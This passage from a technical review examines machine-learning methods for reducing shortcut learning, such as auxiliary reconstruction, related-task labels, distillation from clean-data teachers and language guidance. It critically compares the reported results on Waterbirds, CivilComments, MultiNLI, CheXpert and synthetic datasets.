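Kulkarni and colleagues combine the two tasks in a network whose shared layer multiplies the core feature by a_core and the spurious feature by a_spur. These scales have the same role as those in the earlier two-feature example. One head then predicts the label and another reconstructs the input.

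A large shared layer can hold both features, so the classification head can still use the shortcut. The researchers therefore fixed |a_core| + |a_spur| at either 0.1 or 10. They also fixed the overall size of the reconstruction head so that it could not compensate for a small shared layer.

Under the tight limit, the network cannot reconstruct either feature well, so the two compete for weight. The core feature wins because putting weight on it lowers the loss more. Starting from w = 0, a small increase in a feature's weight lowers the loss at a rate of E[x²], which is 1.6 for the core feature and 1.1 for the spurious one.

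In the joint training, the reconstruction loss counted ten times as much as the classification loss. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Tight limit (0.1) | Loose limit (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 64.15% | 48.30% |
| Classification and reconstruction | 94.02% | 0.0% |

With the loose limit, adding reconstruction did harm, and the network got every example in the worst group wrong. The limit alone gave a modest improvement, and the limit combined with reconstruction gave a very large one.

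The figure of 94.02% is slightly higher than the stated variances allow. A linear classifier can reach a worst-group accuracy of at most about 90% on these data, which it does by ignoring the spurious feature. The experiment may have used 0.6 as a standard deviation rather than a variance, which would raise the maximum to about 95%. The core feature would still have the larger reconstruction weight.

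An earlier experiment also suggests that limiting a model's capacity helps it avoid a shortcut only if something in training penalises the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers of different sizes on Waterbirds and gave the rare groups extra weight. A small model with 90 random features had the best worst-group accuracy, at 73.4%, while models large enough to fit the training set perfectly reached 57.6% at most. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly. The extra weight provided the penalty in this experiment, and the reconstruction loss provided it in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment.

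### Results on real data

For real data, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a penalty on the shared representation:

L = L_end + α_aux·L_aux + α_reg·(‖h_end‖₁ + ‖h_aux‖₁)

L_end is the classification loss and L_aux is the reconstruction loss. The vectors h_end and h_aux are the activations that the shared body passes to the two heads. The L1 norm, ‖h‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's activations, so the penalty pushes many of them towards zero. The team tried values of about 0.37, 1 and 2.72 for each α.

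The experiments started from pretrained models, a vision transformer for images and BERT for text. The auxiliary task was each model's pretraining task of filling in hidden patches of a picture or hidden words of a sentence. It used only the classification data, so the model saw no new pictures or sentences.

The experiments used Waterbirds and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of eight demographic identities are the spurious features.

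Kulkarni and colleagues compared their method with plain training and three alternatives. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model briefly, notes which training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. They are often the ones where the shortcut fails, so the method can emphasise distinguishing examples without anyone having to label them. Bitrate-constrained DRO also reweights examples, but only according to fairly simple rules. GroupDRO, described earlier, minimises the worst group's loss using the group label of every training example. Kulkarni and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, since the other methods use group labels only on the validation data, to choose settings.

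| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.4 ± 1.4 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.9 ± 2.5 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.7 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 0.8 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| Reconstruction with L1 penalty | 87.5 ± 2.7 | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 68.2 ± 3.2 |
| GroupDRO | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

These are worst-group accuracies in percent, with standard deviations across random seeds. If each figure is the mean of five runs, the 2.1-point gain over plain training on Waterbirds has a standard error of about 1.4, so it could easily be chance. The 2.1-point gain on MultiNLI is suggestive, with a standard error of about 0.9. The 6.9-point gain on CivilComments is about four times its standard error.

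The CivilComments comparison has another problem. The team ran the Waterbirds baselines themselves but took those for MultiNLI and CivilComments from Idrissi and colleagues (2022). They also ran their own baseline on a 5% sample of CivilComments, where plain training scored 67.4 ± 2.1 and their method 69.4 ± 1.7. That plain-training score is six points higher than the borrowed one, which is odd given that it used a twentieth of the data. The test sets differ, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but differences in set-up probably account for part of the method's 6.9-point gain on the full dataset.

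The method beat Just Train Twice by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.2 on MultiNLI and 0.4 on CivilComments, but only the MultiNLI difference is much larger than its standard error. The two methods therefore look about equally good. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the method closed only a fifth to a quarter of the gap between plain training and groupDRO.

### Whether reconstruction caused the gains

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the auxiliary task and the penalty separately. In the table below, "labels" means they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and "no labels" means they chose by average accuracy.

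| Added to plain training | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, no labels | CivilComments sample, labels | CivilComments sample, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.4 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 67.4 ± 2.1 | 51.6 ± 5.6 |
| L1 penalty | 86.4 ± 1.4 | 82.0 ± 5.4 | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 51.6 ± 4.0 |
| Reconstruction | 85.3 ± 2.4 | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 58.3 ± 6.6 |
| Both | 87.5 ± 2.7 | 83.3 ± 3.4 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 53.7 ± 4.3 |

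The paper argues for using reconstruction and the penalty together because only the combination beat plain training in all four columns. But none of its gains clearly exceeds the variation between seeds. In the last column, reconstruction without the penalty did better than the combination, although the theory predicts that reconstruction needs a capacity limit. On Waterbirds, reconstruction alone gave no improvement, and the penalty alone gave about half of the combination's improvement.

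The choice of settings made more difference than the choice of method. Plain training on the CivilComments sample scored 15.8 points higher when the team chose settings using group labels.

The penalty also constrains the network less than the limit in the artificial experiment did, because the network can shrink all its activations and enlarge the weights in its heads without changing its answers. Weight decay discourages this somewhat, but the team did not fix the size of the heads as they had before. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) similarly reports that regularisation methods in general can leave spurious information in a model's internal concepts, and that the model can go on using it.

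Kulkarni and colleagues found little correlation between worst-group accuracy and the weight on the reconstruction task in the loss. One would expect a stronger correlation if reconstruction were what improved accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.09 on Waterbirds and 0.06 on the CivilComments sample. For the strength of the penalty, it was 0.41 and −0.30, so a stronger penalty tended to help on Waterbirds and hurt on CivilComments. They tried only three values of each setting, so these correlations are limited evidence.

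They then replaced the reconstruction tasks. On Waterbirds they used SimCLR, which involves no reconstruction and instead trains a network to recognise whether two altered pictures come from the same original. Worst-group accuracy was 87.2 ± 1.6, about the same as with reconstruction. On the CivilComments sample they had BERT predict each next word instead of filling in hidden ones, and the gain disappeared (67.3 ± 1.4). The team suggests that next-word prediction suits BERT poorly because BERT reads text in both directions, and advises using a model's own pretraining task.

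Pretraining made by far the largest difference. When the team trained the vision transformer from scratch on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 10.1 ± 2.9% with plain training, 12.0 ± 3.2% with the team's method, and 49.9 ± 4.0% with Just Train Twice. When they chose settings without group labels, their method scored 1.65%, below plain training's 4.5%. On the CivilComments sample, their method was again close to plain training and behind Just Train Twice.

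Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of the auxiliary task. Waterbirds has too few training images for a network to learn to fill in hidden patches well, and a task the network can't solve does little to shape its features. This is plausible, but pretraining raised the result of plain training from 10.1% to 85.4%, so the useful features were mostly there before the auxiliary task began. The auxiliary task may have helped the model keep those features during fine-tuning, which would also explain why the match with the pretraining task seemed to matter for BERT. SimCLR's success on Waterbirds fits this explanation less well, though it too could have preserved general visual features.

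### When reconstruction favours the shortcut

The reconstruction weight depends on σ² + μ², the overall size of a feature, whereas the classifier's reliance on a feature depends on how consistently it goes with the label. The formulas above show what happens when the features change. The classifier columns give each feature's average contribution to the score, which is its least-squares weight times μ.

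| Features | Reconstruction weight, core | Reconstruction weight, spurious | Classifier, core | Classifier, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original variances (core 0.6, spurious 0.1) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| Variances swapped | 0.52 | 0.62 | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| Original variances, spurious feature centred on ±2 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.08 |

When the variances are swapped, reconstruction favours the spurious feature. The classifier would do well alone, so the auxiliary task can only do harm. If the shared layer's capacity is tightly limited and the reconstruction loss has a large enough weight, the auxiliary task could push the core feature out of that layer.

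The last row is more worrying because the spurious feature is both large and precise, so reconstruction and classification both favour it. A pond that fills most of a photograph may well be such a feature, because it accounts for many of the pixels and is easy to recognise.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, give reasons to expect this problem in real images. They analysed a linear network trained on a weighted sum of a classification loss and a reconstruction loss. As the weight on reconstruction grows, the shared representation moves towards the directions in which the pixels vary most, which are often poor for recognising objects. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, a network reached 45% accuracy when given only the highest-variance directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when given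 only the lowest-variance directions, which explained 20%.

Reconstruction and classification were well aligned on images without backgrounds, even when the representation had only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all reduced the alignment. With enough capacity, the representation can hold the features useful for both tasks. A tight limit leaves room mainly for those useful for reconstruction, which in a photograph may describe the background. So the capacity limit that helped the classifier on artificial data could make a classifier worse on real images.

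Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in their linear setting, adding Gaussian noise to the input does not change how useful the learned features are for classification. The artificial experiment used such noise, but a tight limit would favour the core feature even without it, because the rates of 1.6 and 1.1 above would be the same. Masking, which Kulkarni and colleagues used on real data, can change which features a network learns. Masking improved the agreement between the tasks on CIFAR-100, but most forms of masking reduced it on a set of handwritten Arabic digits.

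Other work suggests the same. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) found that the highest-variance features of networks trained to fill in masked images held pixel-level detail rather than information about what the image showed. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared reconstruction with joint embedding. Joint-embedding methods, such as SimCLR, train a network to give altered versions of an image similar internal representations, without rebuilding any pixels. They proved that, for linear models, reconstruction is preferable when irrelevant features are small and joint embedding is preferable when they are large.

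Their experiments with deep networks fit this result. As they made image corruptions more severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked reconstruction method, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding methods. However, the irrelevant features in this work are noise unrelated to the label, so it tests robustness to distraction rather than to shortcuts.

### Later results

The closest counter-result comes from text. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a model from scratch on CivilComments, with and without an added loss for predicting the words of each comment. The added loss made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy, which was 35.7% without it and 35.4% with it. Kulkarni and colleagues' method also failed without pretraining, although Li and colleagues did not use an L1 penalty.

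Li and colleagues got 61.4% from the same architecture by using word prediction differently. They trained the model to predict a comment from its label. To classify a new comment, they tried each label and chose the one that made the comment most probable. The generative model itself produces the answer, so there is no separate head that could use only a small part of what the model has learned. However, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

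In a simplified version with artificial data, generative classification beat ordinary classification when the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, but did consistently worse when it was 0.6. It therefore works best when the core feature varies little. Reconstruction as an auxiliary task favours a core feature that varies a lot, so results for one method are weak evidence about the other.

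*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also trains a classifier and a reconstruction task together, but it uses reconstruction to help separate the features into different dimensions, not to choose between them. It then penalises the classifier for being sensitive to the dimensions most correlated with the label. This directly targets the classifier's reliance on those dimensions, but presumably also risks suppressing a core feature that is strongly correlated with the label.

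The 2023 scores are no longer competitive on Waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 86.7% for Just Train Twice, 89.9% for groupDRO and 92.9% for DFR, which retrains a model's last layer on balanced data. These figures are only roughly comparable with Kulkarni and colleagues' 87.5%, because they may come from different networks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% from pretraining designed to make representations insensitive to backgrounds, even when the Waterbirds training set contained no exceptions to the shortcut. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) instead generates new training images, using a detector trained on 287 roughly labelled examples to separate foreground from background.

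## When do labels from related tasks reduce shortcut use?

A reconstruction loss uses only information already in the input, whereas labels for a related task can add information from another sensor, dataset or model. Such labels have reduced shortcut use in several experiments, but the large gains mostly depended on data in which the shortcut failed or was absent.

Suppose designers want a network to identify land cover from satellite measurements, and they also have climate data for every location. They can give the network the climate data as an additional input, or they can train it to predict the climate data as an auxiliary task. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared these two uses of extra information.

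### Why extra inputs can hurt in new settings

Xie and colleagues start with a linear model. Let x be the input, y the target and z the extra information. Both y and z depend on x through a small set of features, w = Bx. Both can also depend on a hidden variable u, which x does not reveal:

y = θ_w·w + θ_u·u + ε

z = A·w + C·u

Here ε is noise with variance σ². The designers have a limited number of labelled examples from the training distribution. They also have unlimited unlabelled pairs of x and z, including pairs from the places where they will use the model.

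A baseline that predicts y from x alone cannot account for u, so its average squared error is at least σ² + σ_u², where σ_u² is the variance in y due to u. A model that also receives z can infer u by comparing z with x, so its error approaches σ² as the number of labelled examples grows. Given enough labels, extra inputs therefore reduce error on the training distribution whenever u affects y.

They can increase error in a new setting because the model has to estimate its weights from limited, noisy data. In Xie and colleagues' example, x is a single number and z has two parts, z₁ = x + u₁ and z₂ = u₂. The target is y = x + u₁ + ε, so the best rule is to predict z₁ and ignore z₂. But the model will give z₂ a small weight because of chance correlations in the training sample. That weight adds little error while z₂ stays small, but it adds a lot if z₂ varies much more in the new setting.

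Suppose σ² = 1 and there are 100 labelled examples, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the pair (u₁, u₂) spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. The error on the training distribution is about 1.03 with the extra inputs and 1.26 without them. If the variance of u₂ then rises from 0.25 to 100, the error rises to about 5.0 with the extra inputs and stays at 1.26 without them.

This problem is milder than a typical shortcut. The rule linking x and z to y is the same everywhere in this model, so enough labelled examples would remove the error, whereas more examples of the same kind would not remove a shortcut that fits all of them.

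### When predicting the information helps

The alternative is to first train a network to predict z from x through a narrow layer with only as many units as w has features. This pretraining recovers w, because everything in x that helps predict z passes through w. The designers then use the labelled examples to learn y from the narrow layer.

The network then has to estimate k weights, one for each feature in w, instead of d weights, one for each input. On the training distribution, the error from estimating weights with n examples is roughly the number of weights divided by n, times the noise variance. With d = 100, k = 5, n = 1,000 and a noise variance of 1, this error falls from about 0.1 to 0.005. Xie and colleagues prove that the expected test error is no higher than the baseline's, however much the inputs shift.

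Their proof requires several conditions:

- all the models are linear, and y depends on x only through the features that also determine z
- z contains enough separate measurements to recover all of w
- u is independent of x and averages zero in both the old and the new setting
- unlabelled data are unlimited, and the labelled examples are at least as many as the dimensions of x and u combined

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the narrow layer can discard anything in x that has no effect on z, even if y depends on it. But y doesn't have to depend on everything in w. If z describes the background of a photograph, the layer will keep the background, and the theorem still holds because the baseline could use the background too. The proof also assumes that the input features vary separately enough for the labels to distinguish them, so it doesn't cover cases where a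 core feature and a shortcut always agree in training.

### Results on photographs and satellite data

Xie and colleagues tested both approaches on three datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network classified gender, and the new setting was people wearing hats. The extra information was seven attributes such as beards and makeup. In the cropland dataset, the network judged whether a satellite image showed mostly cropland. The extra information was the location's coordinates and vegetation-related light bands. The network trained on Iowa, Missouri and Illinois and was tested on Indiana and Kentucky. In the land-cover dataset, the extra information was climate data and the new setting was Africa.

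| Method | CelebA, familiar | CelebA, new | Cropland, familiar | Cropland, new | Land cover, familiar | Land cover, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.5 | 72.6 | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| Extra information as input | 92.4 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| Extra information as auxiliary task | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| In-N-Out | 93.4 | 79.4 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

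These accuracies are percentages averaged over five trials. Used as inputs, the extra information raised accuracy in familiar settings on all three datasets but lowered it in new places on both satellite datasets. When the researchers left out the coordinates on the cropland dataset and kept the vegetation bands as inputs, accuracy in the new states was 1.5 points above the baseline. The coordinates helped the network fill in gaps between known locations, but what it learned from them did not carry over to other states.

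The auxiliary task improved accuracy in all three new settings, by 5.0, 1.3 and 2.7 points, although the 90% intervals for land cover overlap slightly. On CelebA, extra inputs worked almost as well, presumably because a beard is equally informative whether or not the person is wearing a hat.

On familiar land-cover data, the auxiliary task lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 72.5%. The theorem applies to every test distribution, including the training distribution, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed here. Perhaps climate depends on too few of the features that identify land cover.

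The gain on land cover also seems to depend on unlabelled data from Africa. In a smaller experiment with equal amounts of data, accuracy in Africa was 57.7% when the network learned to predict climate from non-African data only, 59.3% from African data only, and 59.8% from both. The intervals again overlap, and the choice of region made no significant difference on cropland.

The paper's method, In-N-Out, combines the two approaches. A model that receives the extra inputs labels many unlabelled examples from the familiar setting, where those inputs are reliable. A second model, pretrained on the auxiliary task, then learns from these labels without receiving the extra inputs. This mainly restored the accuracy lost in familiar settings because of the auxiliary task, but it also improved accuracy slightly in new ones.

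Extra inputs can be the better choice when they are causes of the outcome. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) analyses diagnosis from images or heart recordings when facts about the patient also influence the disease. If the mix of patients changes, the relation between image and disease changes, but the image and patient facts together still predict the disease in the same way. Designers therefore need to know why the extra information predicts the target.

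### Related language tasks and rare counterexamples

In the *In-N-Out* experiments, the auxiliary task came before the main one. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) instead trained language models with multitask learning, using a separate head for each dataset. They studied two shortcuts based on word overlap.

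The first shortcut affects MultiNLI, where a model can usually assume that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. This assumption often fails in a test set called HANS. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not imply it. The second shortcut affects QQP, a dataset of question pairs in which the model has to recognise paraphrases. Pairs with the same words are usually paraphrases in QQP, but in a test set called PAWS they often differ in meaning because two words have changed places.

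Counterexamples make up less than 0.2% of each training set, with 727 among MultiNLI's 393,000 examples and 247 among QQP's 364,000.

For the MultiNLI task, Tu and colleagues added QQP, the PAWS training data and SNLI, an older inference dataset. For the QQP task, they added MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS. They used two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text.

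| Test set | BERT, one task | BERT, several tasks | RoBERTa, one task | RoBERTa, several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| PAWS, from QQP questions | 36.1 | 45.9 | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| PAWS, from Wikipedia | 46.9 | 52.0 | 49.6 | 57.7 |

Accuracy on the ordinary test sets changed by at most one point. The auxiliary datasets helped both models on PAWS, but helped only BERT on HANS. The HANS gain is less certain than the paper suggests, because the paper gives the standard deviation of BERT's 62.5% accuracy as 3.4 in one place and 0.2 in another.

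The auxiliary datasets built to break the shortcut did not contribute the most. Leaving HANS out of the training for QQP lowered accuracy on PAWS by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MultiNLI lowered it by 3.6. Many of HANS's 30,000 examples contradict the overlap rule, but they trained a different head, so the QQP head could presumably go on using word overlap.

The counterexamples in the main task mattered much more. Tu and colleagues removed them from the multitask training of BERT and compared the effect with removing the same number of random examples:

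| Removed from multitask training | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3 |
| 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI | 44.3 |
| 727 random examples from MultiNLI | 45.0 |

Without the 228 pairs, multitask training scored only 2.1 points higher than training on QQP alone. Tu and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary tasks helped BERT generalise from the few counterexamples it had, but did not teach it to handle a pattern it had never seen. However, the 36.1% for QQP alone comes from training that included the counterexamples. A full comparison would also need the single-task result without them, which might be lower and so show a larger benefit from the auxiliary tasks.

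The results on HANS support the same conclusion. HANS tests three kinds of misleading overlap. In one kind, the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, and 85% of MultiNLI's counterexamples are of this kind. Multitask training raised BERT's accuracy on it from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the other two kinds rose only from 59.1% to 61.9% and from 52.7% to 53.1%.

The benefit came from combining the added tasks with the counterexamples. The added tasks probably gave BERT better features for comparing sentences, and the counterexamples trained the main head to use them. Longer training on a single task also helped. BERT's accuracy on the misleading test sets kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, although ordinary accuracy had levelled off after three. This is consistent with the earlier result that more thorough optimisation can rule out a proxy when some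 examples distinguish it from the intended goal.

### A teacher trained on clean images

Another model can provide the labels. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to match the predictions of a "teacher". In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut and used it to guide a student trained on images with the shortcut.

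They attached a probe to each of several internal layers in both networks, to predict the diagnosis from that layer. The student's loss was

L = L_CE + Σ_i D_KL(p_i ‖ q_i)

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. The vectors p_i and q_i are the student's and teacher's class probabilities at layer i, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. The sum includes the final output, so the loss trains the student to match the teacher's predictions throughout the network, including the teacher's uncertainty in early layers.

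One task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Boland and colleagues added one of three artificial shortcuts to the student's training images: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. In the hardest condition, the shortcut matched the diagnosis perfectly. The teacher's clean images made up 20% of the original training set, and the student never trained on them.

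The researchers measured shortcut use by the sensitivity gap, the difference between the share of diseased patients the network detects when the shortcut agrees with the diagnosis and the share it detects when the shortcut does not. A gap of 1 means the network detects every diseased patient in one group and none in the other. The researchers also reported AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. Ranking patients at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

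| Shortcut | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, distillation | Gap, clean training | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, distillation | AUC, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.377 | 0.131 | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| Fixed square | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Moving square | 0.991 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.752 |

These very large gains required the student to match the teacher's internal layers. When it matched only the teacher's final output, the gaps were still 0.83, 0.66 and 0.42. On a dataset of skin lesions, a teacher trained on only 56 images reduced the bias substantially.

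The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rival methods, which apparently trained only on the corrupted images. Those images contained no counterexamples in this condition, whereas the teacher had learned from clean images. A more direct test would train an ordinary network on the clean and corrupted images together.

Boland and colleagues also replaced the teacher with a penalty on confident predictions in the internal layers. This reduced the gaps on CheXpert to 0.351, 0.109 and 0.140, so discouraging early confidence accounts for much of the reduction in shortcut use. But AUC was only 0.635, 0.677 and 0.673, which suggests that the teacher's main additional contribution was information about the disease.

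The researchers then also put the shortcut into the teacher's data, in 5%, 10% or 15% of diseased patients and in no healthy ones. The shortcut's prevalence in the student's data was 85%. The student did about as well as a network trained on clean data when the shortcut was the moving square, even at 15% in the teacher's data, but its performance dropped noticeably at just 5% when the shortcut was the noise or the fixed square. People curating a teacher's data should therefore remove the most conspicuous shortcuts first. A teacher that relied heavily on the shortcut would presumably harm the student's performance more.

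A teacher can also pass on other faults. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation transfers a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as the student depends more on the teacher. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), only the teacher's input contained the shortcut, so the student could not rely on it, unlike the students in the X-ray experiments. The student became more overconfident, but its classification score did not change.

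### Guidance from a language model

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used a language model that had never seen the images. A frozen language model turns a written description of each class into a vector. An added loss then trains the image network so that similarities between images match similarities between the descriptions of their classes:

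L = L_cls + λ·(1/N²)·‖S_v − S_l‖²

N is the number of images in a batch. S_v contains the similarity between the network's features for each pair of images, and S_l contains the similarity between the corresponding descriptions. The researchers also tried an "implicit" version with no added loss, which passes the image features through a frozen block of the language model before they reach the classifier.

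The tests of both versions used Waterbirds, a version of CelebA where hair colour was a shortcut for gender, and small photographs with a different colour tint for each class.

| Test | Baseline | Added loss | Frozen language block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, overall | 61.3 | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| CelebA, women who are not blonde | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Waterbirds, overall | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
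| Tinted photographs | 16.5 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

The gains on CelebA are large. On Waterbirds, however, the network still misclassified about 80% of waterbirds on land, and the gain on tinted photographs is within the variation between runs.

The language may have contributed little to the CelebA gain. With two classes, the matrix S_l contains only two values, which are 1 for images of the same class and the similarity of the two descriptions for all other pairs. The loss therefore mostly pulls images of the same class together, which requires only the ordinary labels. When Gowda and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, accuracy was still 68.9%, and with a language model that had random weights it was 67.3%. Swapping the two descriptions would leave S_l unchanged, so either the team shuffled them in some other way or the gap between 68.9% and 72.1% is noise.

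They conclude that the meaning of the descriptions drives the gains. This conclusion is more convincing for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs and therefore many more similarities to learn. Shuffling the descriptions there reduced accuracy below the baseline.

The frozen block raises a similar doubt. When the researchers scrambled its pretrained weights, accuracy on CelebA was 70.9%, so about two thirds of the gain remained without intact language knowledge. A block with random weights gave 57.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.1, so pretrained weights do seem to matter in some way. But the block receives each image as a single token, so its attention mechanism can't be selecting relevant parts of the image in the way the paper suggests.

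Gowda and colleagues did not test a language source that has the same shortcut as the images. In a two-class task, a description of waterbirds that mentions lakes could change only the single similarity between the two classes. With many classes, descriptions that mention habitats would make bird classes from the same habitat more similar, and the added loss could then reward the network for encoding backgrounds.

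### Conditions for a benefit

Most of the large gains relied on some data in which the shortcut failed or was missing, such as QQP's rare counterexamples or the teacher's clean X-rays. The tinted photographs included no such data, and language guidance barely helped there. If every training image of a class has the same tint, a network that uses only the tint can satisfy both the similarity loss and the classification loss. The CelebA result may be an exception, because Gowda and colleagues describe the conflicting groups as "rare or unseen" in training. If they were unseen, the added loss must have changed which features the network used, even though the training data contained no counterexamples.

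The added signal also has to influence the features that the main task uses. It does so through a narrow shared layer in the linear theory, and through matching internal layers in the X-ray experiments. Adding HANS with its own head, or matching only the teacher's final output, had much weaker effects. In another study of chest X-rays, multitask training did not remove the shortcuts.

Finally, the source of the signal has to be largely free of the shortcut, especially if the shortcut is easy to learn. Designers therefore usually need some idea of the shortcut before choosing the auxiliary task.

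## When do additional tasks create new shortcuts?

An additional task can create a shortcut if its labels correlate with the main task's labels in training but not later. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows, with the auxiliary task of naming the scene in each photograph. The auxiliary task trains the layers that both tasks share to encode pastures clearly. If most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, the cow classifier can use the pasture instead of the cow. Hu, Zhao and colleagues analysed this mechanism in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) and tested it on data where they controlled the correlation.

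### How a second label makes a feature misleading

Let tasks a and b have labels y_a and y_b, each +1 or −1 equally often, and let m be the probability that the two labels agree. Each label produces its own feature, x_a or x_b. Let r_a be the odds that y_a = +1 judging by x_a alone, and r_b the odds that y_b = +1 judging by x_b alone. After some rearranging, Hu and colleagues' result is that the best prediction of y_a from both features has the odds

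r_a · (m·r_b + 1 − m) / (m + (1 − m)·r_b)

If m = 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and x_b has no influence. Suppose instead that m = 0.9, x_a favours +1 by 3 to 1, and x_b is clear evidence that y_b = −1. The fraction is then about 1/9, so the odds fall to 1 to 3 and the classifier predicts −1, which is the best answer in training. But if the labels later become independent, the correct odds return to 3 to 1, and the classifier gets three quarters of such cases wrong.

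The formula does not depend on multitask learning. A network trained only on task a receives the same inputs, and x_b predicts y_a just as well. Hu and colleagues assume that such a network can leave x_b out of its representation, but training somewhat favours including it. The second task mainly makes x_b easier to use, which corresponds to raising the scale of the spurious feature in the earlier two-feature example. Single-task networks would therefore probably rely on x_b somewhat, and multitask networks would rely on it more.

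Hu and colleagues measured this with a spurious score, the share of the output's gradient that falls on non-causal features:

ρ = Σ Grad(F) over non-causal features / Σ Grad(F) over all features

Grad(F) is the absolute gradient of the network's output with respect to feature F, summed over the dataset. The experiments used two artificial datasets. In Multi-SEM, the features are random numbers generated from the two labels, as in the analysis above. In Multi-MNIST, each picture shows two handwritten digits side by side, and each task is to name one of them. Some pairs of digits occur only in training and others only in the test set, so the left digit is a misleading clue to the right one.

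| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, multitask | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 93.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy after the correlation changed | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

The multitask networks fitted the training data slightly better, so interference between the two tasks during training does not explain their worse performance. Their spurious scores were higher than the single-task networks' scores, but those were also well above zero. On Multi-MNIST, the single-task network's score was more than half the multitask network's. The score measures only the effect of very small changes to the input. Replacing the other digit altogether would test reliance on it more directly.

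The harm grew with the number of tasks. From two tasks to eight, multitask accuracy fell from 84.6% to 71.9% and single-task accuracy from 87.4% to 79.7%, so the gap between them widened from 2.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The paper labels these results Multi-SEM, but the two-task figures are identical to those for Multi-MNIST, so it is unclear which dataset the results come from.

### Routing each task to its own features

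Hu and colleagues propose replacing the single shared body with several modules, usually eight. Each task t has a weight between 0 and 1 for each module, and its head reads the weighted sum of the modules' outputs. One penalty discourages the modules from encoding correlated information. Others push most of the weights towards zero while keeping all the modules in use. The last penalty is for modules that help a task in one environment but not in another:

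Σ_t Σ_e (1/E) · ‖g_t,e − ḡ_t‖²

Here g_t,e is the gradient of task t's loss in environment e with respect to the task's module weights, ḡ_t is its average over environments, and E is the number of environments. A module that encodes the left digit may help predict the right digit on one set of pairs but make predictions worse on another. The gradients then differ, which increases the penalty.

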